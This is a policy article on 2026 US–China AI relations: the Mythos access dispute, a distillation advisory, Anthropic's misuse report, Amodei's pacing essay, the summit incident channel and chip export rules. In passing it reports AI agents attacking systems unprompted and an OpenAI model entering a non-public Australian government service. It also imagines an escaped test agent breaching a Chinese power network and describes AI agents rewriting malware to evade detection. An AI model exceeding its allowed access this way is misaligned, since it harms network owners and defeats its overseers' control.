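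Translation makes the line harder to draw, because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The Chinese researcher Zhu Yan made this point in a much friendlier Yuyuantantian post on October 1, 央视新闻's *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026) ("Picking the 'low-hanging fruit' of China–US AI cooperation"). Zhu wrote that Americans worry about AI destroying humanity, while China is more concerned with specific harms from systems already in use, and proposed that the two sides begin by agreeing on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. The August demand for a jointly drawn line was similar, but it was part of the terms for holding the talks, while Zhu suggested discussing the question in the talks themselves.

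### The September 8 advisory

On September 8, the FBI, the NSA and CISA jointly accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models such as Claude and GPT. The Next Web named DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among them. The agencies called the efforts "aggressive, malicious", according to the Associated Press article in ABC7 Los Angeles. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, said many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in AI.

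In the advisory, three agencies made an accusation that had previously come mainly from AI companies and White House officials. The ministry's reply only partly addressed their objection, which was to unauthorized copying rather than distillation in general.

To Chinese readers, the accusation also looked awkward coming from the NSA, because three weeks earlier the New York Times had reported that the agency was using Mythos to study weaknesses in Chinese networks. Copying a model's answers breaks a contract, whereas looking for a way into a network is preparation for espionage, something both governments readily do.

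Beijing answered the advisory only with words. An advisory doesn't sanction anybody, so this restraint fits what Bloomberg's sources had said about its plans.

### Anthropic's threat report

The same week, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on the misuse of Claude from December 2025 to August 2026. It covers hacking, surveillance, fraud, propaganda, weapons development, biological misuse and distillation. In nearly every case the culprits had used Anthropic's ordinary models. The company found one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. It found no malicious hacking with either.

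The first case in Anthropic's new report is a group it identified as Russian, whereas its November 2025 espionage report was about Chinese hackers. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It had AI agents test whether security products could recognize its malware and, if one did, rewrite and retest the malware until it passed. Anthropic wrote that the methods it had described in November had since spread to criminals and lone individuals.

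This bears on whether criminals could use Mythos against China. The absence of known cases is mildly reassuring, and Anthropic attributes it to its safeguards. But in one of the criminal cases, attackers stole a key that let a company's software use an AI model, then used it to run further attacks for about three weeks. Attackers could steal a vetted organization's access to Mythos in the same way.

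The report is much less informative about what an American agency might do. Anthropic was looking for people who abused its services, so an NSA analyst working with its permission would not appear in the report. The report would also hardly have reassured anyone who shared Yuyuantantian's complaint about monitoring, because it showed that Anthropic knew one operator's aliases and the attackers' tools and planned targets. Anthropic had good reason to look, but a Chinese company using Claude without permission could infer how much Anthropic might know about it too.

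### Amodei's argument for slowing down

On September 12, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also cited the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

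He wanted companies to give safety work time to catch up, but did not ask them to stop training models. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He had seen little use in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

His plan had three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this immediately.
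- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that worldwide pacing "will require cooperation with China", but also that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his two reasons. Projects associated with the Communist Party, he wrote, would run safety risks that American companies were trying to prevent. If they avoided those risks, they could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

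Democracies could therefore slow down only by as much as they were ahead. If American companies led by eight months, they could slow down by up to eight months in total before a Chinese company overtook them. If China has fewer chips, the lead grows and the Americans can be more careful. On this reasoning, export controls are part of the safety plan. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centers abroad.

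Anthropic had made much the same case for controls in May in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, which called computing power the most important ingredient in frontier AI. The September essay added the argument that slowing China down might make everyone safer.

### The case against the essay

An editorial in Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, called the essay a "Cold War playbook," according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei was asking China to cooperate while trying to weaken it. Speaking to the Associated Press, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society, an American institution, asked what cooperation would look like if Washington wants China's help with safety while restricting its computing power.

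In a television interview, Amodei made a comparison with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons by treaty while American export controls kept technology from the Soviets. This precedent only partly supports his plan, because both sides gave something up in those treaties. Under Amodei's plan, China would accept limits on its AI and still be unable to buy the best chips. In return, it would face a smaller risk of an AI disaster. Chinese officials might find that worthwhile if they thought such a disaster was as close as he did, but there is no sign that they do.

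Other critics thought Anthropic was protecting its business. Global Times ran the headline *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, one of the experts the newspaper consulted, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Karpf, an American critic, noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. He doubted that the industry should police itself.

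Anthropic would clearly benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, and Amodei argued that pacing need not make developers lose their commercial advantage. He had also committed Anthropic to outside evaluators before any competitor agreed to do the same. A company can profit from a policy that is right. Bauschard has a better objection, which concerns how China would respond to chip controls, since that determines whether they make AI safer. Faced with an overwhelming American lead, Chinese leaders might think they were running out of time to act and take risks. Anthropic's request for a bigger lead would do little to reassure officials who already feared Mythos.

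Bauschard also saw a contradiction in the essay. Amodei warned that AI might escape human control, but when he discussed China he assumed that it would obey the government that owned it. Amodei presented these as alternatives, which weakens the objection. If Chinese developers lost control of their models, the result would be a disaster, and if they kept control, the Chinese military would have a powerful weapon. The same reasoning applies to Mythos and the American military, but Amodei didn't treat an American lead as equally dangerous.

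Some people building Chinese AI felt trapped in the same race. On September 13, DeepSeek's Liu Shengyu wrote that holding back would achieve nothing because other companies would carry on and their models would end his career anyway. He said he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Someone like Liu might welcome a limit on the pace of AI development that applied to everyone, but probably not one designed by Anthropic, which he distrusted.

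### The Foreign Ministry's reply

On September 14, a Reuters reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about the essay. The reporter mentioned that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had also called for a slowdown, and that Amodei had described a Chinese advantage as a risk to American security. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, Guo replied that AI mattered to the well-being of all humanity and that everyone should promote its "open and inclusive development". He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI and served no one's interest.

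Guo did not mention Amodei, Anthropic, chips or Mythos. The reporter's question covered both warnings about AI in general and the claim that China was dangerous, and Guo did not say which he considered fear-mongering. He more likely meant only the claim about China, because "confrontation" and "vicious competition" describe a quarrel between countries, and China's official framework for AI risks also treats loss of control as a serious risk.

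Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown, but Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, cited Guo's words as evidence that Xi had rejected one. Xi had spent the weekend at a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi, where he proposed an initiative for open and inclusive AI. Nobody has reported his view on Amodei's plan, if he had one.

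The Next Web reported a harsher official response, in which the Commerce Ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". That would mean the ministry treated a personal blog post as White House policy. The Associated Press instead reported that the ministry was responding to the agencies' advisory, which is more plausible because an advisory from the FBI and the NSA is a US government statement. The Next Web's article draws on a Global Times report about the essay and may have confused the two disputes.

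The Foreign Ministry's answer was much milder than the state press, which is consistent with the friendly atmosphere that Bloomberg's sources said Beijing wanted. A newspaper could accuse Amodei of wanting a cold war, and Yuyuantantian could set conditions for talks, without committing Xi to either position ten days before he was due to meet Trump.

Xiao distrusted Anthropic but still wanted to cooperate on AI. Two weeks after Global Times published her criticism of the company, she told Yuyuantantian that measures to prevent misuse and a channel for reporting AI incidents would serve China's interests.

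The Associated Press reported that the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had called in an article for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. This shows high-level concern from the Chinese official whose job is most relevant to fears about Mythos, but the remark, as quoted, could apply as easily to Chinese models as to American ones.

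### Trump rejects guardrails

Trump was less diplomatic than Guo. On September 13 he played down calls for his government to slow AI development, saying that the United States was ahead of China and "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Forlini reported. He also telephoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage and put him on speaker. Trump told the audience that nothing "Dario said this weekend" would stop American progress.

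In a social media post, Trump said that American AI companies needed no rules at all. This undercut Scott Bessent, who had been promoting guardrails in May, and gave Beijing an example to support Yuyuantantian's complaint. The post wasn't a policy, and Trump's agencies were still testing new models, but a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask how long the testing would last.

The US and Chinese governments both received Anthropic's proposal coldly that day, though they agreed on little else about AI. Trump didn't want to lose the AI race, while Beijing objected to signing an agreement that would leave China behind.

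### Planning the AI talks

The two governments had agreed in May to hold talks on AI, but spent the summer settling who would attend and what they would discuss. Reuters reported in July that Bessent would lead for the United States and that China wanted technical engagement. That would be a change from the Geneva meeting of 2024, to which China sent foreign policy specialists. Chinese officials worried about models like Mythos would have had good reason to want people at the talks who understood them.

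Some American supporters of the talks gave reasons that could only have made Beijing more cautious. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former US officials argued in July that the meetings would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Some Chinese experts had feared since the spring that Americans would get a look inside China's AI companies, and an American official seeking support for the talks at home had to promise more or less that.

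By September the likely agenda was modest. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consulting firm DGA, told Forlini that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, but that an agreement was a long way off. The two sides had not yet agreed on what role governments should play, how to test models, or which ones to test. Julian Gewirtz and Matt Sheehan wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026) that neither country was ready to slow down, but that they had plenty to discuss.

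George Chen of the Asia Group, another consulting firm, thought the leaders might also discuss an agreement not to turn AI into a weapon. That would have come closest to addressing the fear Bloomberg's sources described, but it would have been hard to write because the NSA could describe almost anything it did with Mythos as research or defense. Chen also suggested principles to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI to attack banks or infrastructure. This was more realistic because Bessent had been asking for something similar since May.

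In September the press reported a meeting on AI in Beijing, but the White House denied the reports. Officials eventually held talks on AI just before the summit, which left them little time to prepare anything for the two presidents to approve.

China also waited to confirm that Xi was coming. When a Bloomberg reporter asked on September 18 whether and when Xi would travel to the United States, Guo replied only that the two countries were discussing contacts between their leaders "within the year", according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 18, 2026*. Beijing often announces its leader's trips at the last moment, so the delay was not necessarily a threat to cancel. But it meant China could have withdrawn without publicly breaking a promise if Washington had sanctioned Moonshot or Alibaba that week.

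China announced the state visit on September 21, three days before the meeting. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 21, 2026*, Guo said the presidents would discuss major issues in the relationship and in world peace and development. He spoke of cooperation and managing differences but did not mention AI.

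## The summit of September 24 and what followed

At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. China's published list of results does not mention Mythos, Anthropic, access to American models or cyberattacks. Two months later, Washington made it harder for Chinese developers to use advanced chips abroad. By early December, there was still no clear sign that the next round of AI talks had taken place.

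### The weekend talks in New York

Scott Bessent and Jamieson Greer met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, and its trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, in Manhattan on Sunday, September 20. JPMorgan lent them space at its headquarters for the meeting because security for the United Nations General Assembly was about to close much of midtown, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The bank took no part in the talks, but as a founding member of Project Glasswing it had the access to Mythos that a Chinese representative had asked for in Singapore in April.

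Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism", not a treaty, for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. He told reporters that the world's two leading AI powers needed to move "from opaque to more transparency". Greer said the talks had left out export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen.

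The Chinese delegation didn't say whether it accepted the proposal. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI. The official Chinese account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

Earlier in September, Nikkei had reported that the Americans intended to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask developers in both countries to share information about threats. If they did, the Chinese officials could easily have asked in response what the NSA was doing with Mythos. The public accounts of the meeting don't show whether either side brought up cyberattacks.

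### Two texts and two names

Xi was in the United States from September 23 to 25 and met Trump at the White House on September 24. Late the following night, the Trump administration published its account of the visit, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). China published its own list the next day, in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two passages on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes together, are nearly the same:

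| | White House | China's Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

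*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese list records no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. The two governments were most likely using different names for the same thing, since Trump signed an order on September 29 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order. Although "superintelligence" usually means a machine far more capable than any person, the White House probably did not mean to exclude the models that people use today.

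The difference over the date is also small. A meeting in October would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese. Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, which suggests they counted the New York talks as the first.

Greer said the summit had brought "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). He was partly right, since the leaders had agreed on a dialogue in May and Bessent had proposed the channel the previous Sunday, but he slightly understated the result. After the May summit, only China had announced the dialogue, and the White House fact sheet had not mentioned AI. In September, both governments committed themselves in writing, and China accepted a channel that it had declined to comment on five days earlier.

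The Associated Press reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that the Chinese statement was short on detail (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw more value in the result. He thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management was an attempt to make the leaders' good relations more durable. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also noted the lack of a formal AI agreement and argued that Washington and Beijing needed a habit of talking before a crisis came.

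The two governments described the dialogue differently afterwards. By September 28 China was calling it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

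Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. In August, Yuyuantantian had demanded that American AI companies face the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits before any substantive talks. Beijing agreed to the dialogue even though this demand had not been met. It may have dropped the condition, or it may not consider anything that has happened so far to be substantive talks.

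### What became of the August complaints

The list from China's Foreign Ministry included two giant pandas bound for Zoo Atlanta and the two countries' alliance in the Second World War. It did not mention Anthropic or any other AI company. Neither the list nor the American passage on AI mentioned the two complaints that Bloomberg's sources had described, the fear that Mythos could be used as a weapon and the refusal to let China use it.

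This is good evidence that the leaders settled neither complaint, but poor evidence about what they discussed. Governments use such lists to announce agreements, so an unresolved grievance would not normally appear. Xi raised American cyberattacks in May, and the public learned of it only because Trump mentioned it to reporters on the plane home. Xi could have raised them again in September without the documents mentioning it.

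Chinese officials could later use the phrase "risks and benefits" to raise both complaints, discussing cyberattacks as a risk and asking under "benefits" why a Chinese factory can't buy Fable 5. The dialogue is broader than Bessent's proposal in New York, which covered only incidents. But the Americans have promised only to exchange views, and Anthropic decides whether to sell to China.

During the visit, Xi called publicly for AI to remain "under human control", a principle few people in either government would dispute. The principle matters if the danger is a model that acts against its developers' wishes. But it does little about the danger that officials in Beijing reportedly had in mind, because Mythos would still be under human control if an NSA analyst directed it at a Chinese network.

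The Foreign Ministry also announced that the two countries' militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. If China ever caught the NSA, a Defense Department agency, inside an important network, officers might discuss the matter through military contacts. However, the ministry gave no details, and its wording does not specifically cover cyber operations.

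### One imaginary alert

Berkowitz wrote that some people have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The comparison is useful because the line between Washington and Moscow gave leaders a way to explain themselves before a misunderstanding became a war, but did not stop either country from pointing missiles at the other.

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent one Monday night, and the agent escapes and breaks into the network of a power company in Chongqing. The developers notice a few hours later and call Washington. An official there sends Beijing an alert that explains what happened, lists the internet addresses the agent is using, and describes how to block it.

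Without the alert, engineers in Chongqing would see a skilled intruder coming from American servers and heading for the controls of a power station. Their government, having read that the NSA was looking for weaknesses in Chinese networks, might conclude that an attack had begun and retaliate. With the alert, the engineers would have what they need to shut the agent out, and their leaders would have a reason to wait before retaliating.

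Accidents of roughly this kind have already happened. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Nobody is likely to mistake that accident for an American attack on Australia, but the same accident in a Chinese ministry could look much worse.

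The channel could also help if criminals were responsible, because both governments would want the attack to stop. If a gang had stolen a Glasswing member's login and used Mythos against the power company, Beijing could alert Washington, and Anthropic could close the account. The channel is a sensible answer for any officials in Beijing who were mainly afraid of criminals.

The channel is of little use if the NSA sent the agent. Washington would not warn Beijing, because the operation would depend on secrecy. Beijing could send its own alert and ask for an explanation, but the Americans might deny any knowledge, promise to investigate, or blame a company's runaway test. An innocent government could give any of those answers too, and the channel offers no way to check them. Asking would also tell the NSA that Beijing had noticed the agent. A Chinese security agency would probably prefer to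 watch quietly and learn what it could.

If a working channel leads both governments to expect accidents and explain them to each other, an attacker could pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. Beijing would need a way to check an American explanation, perhaps by seeing the developer's records of what the agent did. American companies would be reluctant to share those records, particularly with a government they accuse of copying their models.

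The channel still makes an accidental war less likely, which may matter more than anything else the two governments could have agreed on in September. But neither government's passage on AI contains a promise not to attack the other's networks.

### Bessent's plans for November

On November 10, a week before another trip to China, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose. He told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command" of the technology. He confirmed that they had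 agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents.

His tone had changed since May, when he said that the United States would write its values into the guardrails and roll them out to the world. Now he spoke of an exchange and of showing how two nations could combine competition with responsibility. He warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, whose interests, he said, would not always coincide.

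Sharing test methods could help Chinese officials who worry about Mythos, but only indirectly. If they learned how American testers measure a model's ability to break into a network, they could run similar tests on Chinese models and on their own defenses, and get a better idea of which networks a model like Mythos could take over. They would not get to use Mythos or learn what the NSA had found with it. Much of the method is already public, since the British institute has described its simulated networks and how the models performed on them.

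China's summary of the September agreement did not mention testing or human judgment, so these were American expectations. Exchanging methods rather than models would at least ease Chinese fears that the United States would use joint safety tests to spy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust could still hinder them.

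By mid-November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report, or what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes cited a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article in which Christopher LaRoche argued that the two countries lacked shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. He worried that one country might mistake a technical event for an attack.

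The Australian case shows how hard it would be to set a threshold for alerts. The OpenAI model entered a government system but is not known to have reached anyone's personal records. An American official might call that a privacy matter for the company to report, while a Chinese official who found the same model in a Chinese ministry might call it a threat to national security. If the threshold is too low, both governments will send too many alerts for anyone to read carefully, but if it is too high, the first alert may arrive after the victim has decided that it is under attack.

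Staffing matters because an AI agent can break into a network within hours, as Claude did in the 2025 espionage campaign. Bessent's department runs the talks for the United States, and He Lifeng is mainly an economic official. Treasury and trade officials can negotiate a channel, but it would need people on call around the clock who can read a technical alert and reach the right power company.

According to EconoTimes, Bessent described a channel for warnings about a government's own models. Such a channel suits accidents, because the developer will often know about them first. It is less clear how it would work for an open-weight model. If someone in Brazil used a copy of Kimi K3 to attack an American hospital, Moonshot might never find out, in which case Beijing would have nothing to report.

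### The meeting in Shenzhen

Both governments had promised another exchange on AI in or by November, but as of November 17 they had not announced a date. No report of a separate AI meeting, or of any result from one, seems to have appeared by early December. A meeting may still have taken place, because officials can hold one at the working level without telling the press.

Trump and Xi may have held the exchange themselves when they met on November 19 in Shenzhen, where Xi was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent had said that their meeting would advance the AI dialogue. If their conversation counted as the exchange, the two governments kept to their timetable. But it would have been a poor substitute for the technical engagement that China reportedly wanted in July, because two presidents with a long agenda were unlikely to work out what an alert should contain.

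Trump and Xi held hands and briefly hugged, and Trump praised their "very special relationship", according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says they agreed to draw up an action plan for what China calls a constructive relationship of strategic stability. Their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. A meeting with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, the same day also brought no new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

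One outlet reported more progress. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to set up minimum guardrails for AI safety. According to the same article, Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and shared a strong interest in it, but had not discussed a definition.

The claim about guardrails needs better support than a short item on a financial news site. If it is right, Trump had changed his position considerably since September, when he was reluctant to add any. "Minimum guardrails" may instead have been an inflated description of the incident channel, which both governments had already announced. A new agreement on how either country may use AI would have been much bigger news.

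### The chip rule of November 19

On the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a new American restriction on Chinese AI developers took effect. It requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been getting around American export controls by renting time on such chips in other countries.

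The rule isn't directly connected to Mythos, but having less computing power will slow Chinese developers' efforts to match the model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited unnamed sources saying Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. Moonshot has an interest in making the rule sound harmful, and the license requirement may not cut off its access completely. Still, any delay would lengthen the period in which Washington has such models and Beijing doesn't.

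The rule also resembles a restriction Dario Amodei had asked for in his September essay. Many people in Washington wanted the same thing, and there is no evidence that the essay caused the rule. But a Chinese official who already saw Anthropic as an arm of American policy would notice that the government imposed this restriction ten weeks after the company asked for a similar one.

The November chip restrictions also show how narrow the September agreement was. Greer had kept chips out of the New York talks, so the restrictions broke no promise. Washington was competing in one area while cooperating in another, as Bessent had said it would. Chinese officials could likewise conclude that cyberattacks would break no promise, since the published agreement did not restrict them either.

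### Beijing's response and the question of access

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in October and November, but neither statement announced a sanction on an American AI developer or added one to a Chinese list. Beijing had reason to be careful, because punishing an American AI company would have put some of September's trade gains at risk. The leaders had extended their trade truce by two months, into January, and arranged tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods.

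China's access to Mythos did not depend on the summit. The published agreement did not require Anthropic to change its rules, and the company was still limiting Mythos to vetted organizations in November. The American government could press Anthropic to drop its ban on Chinese-controlled customers, but it had little reason to do so while it was tightening controls on chips.

The two presidents' next chance to discuss any of this was the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they expected to meet for the fourth time that year. Meanwhile, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defense bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).
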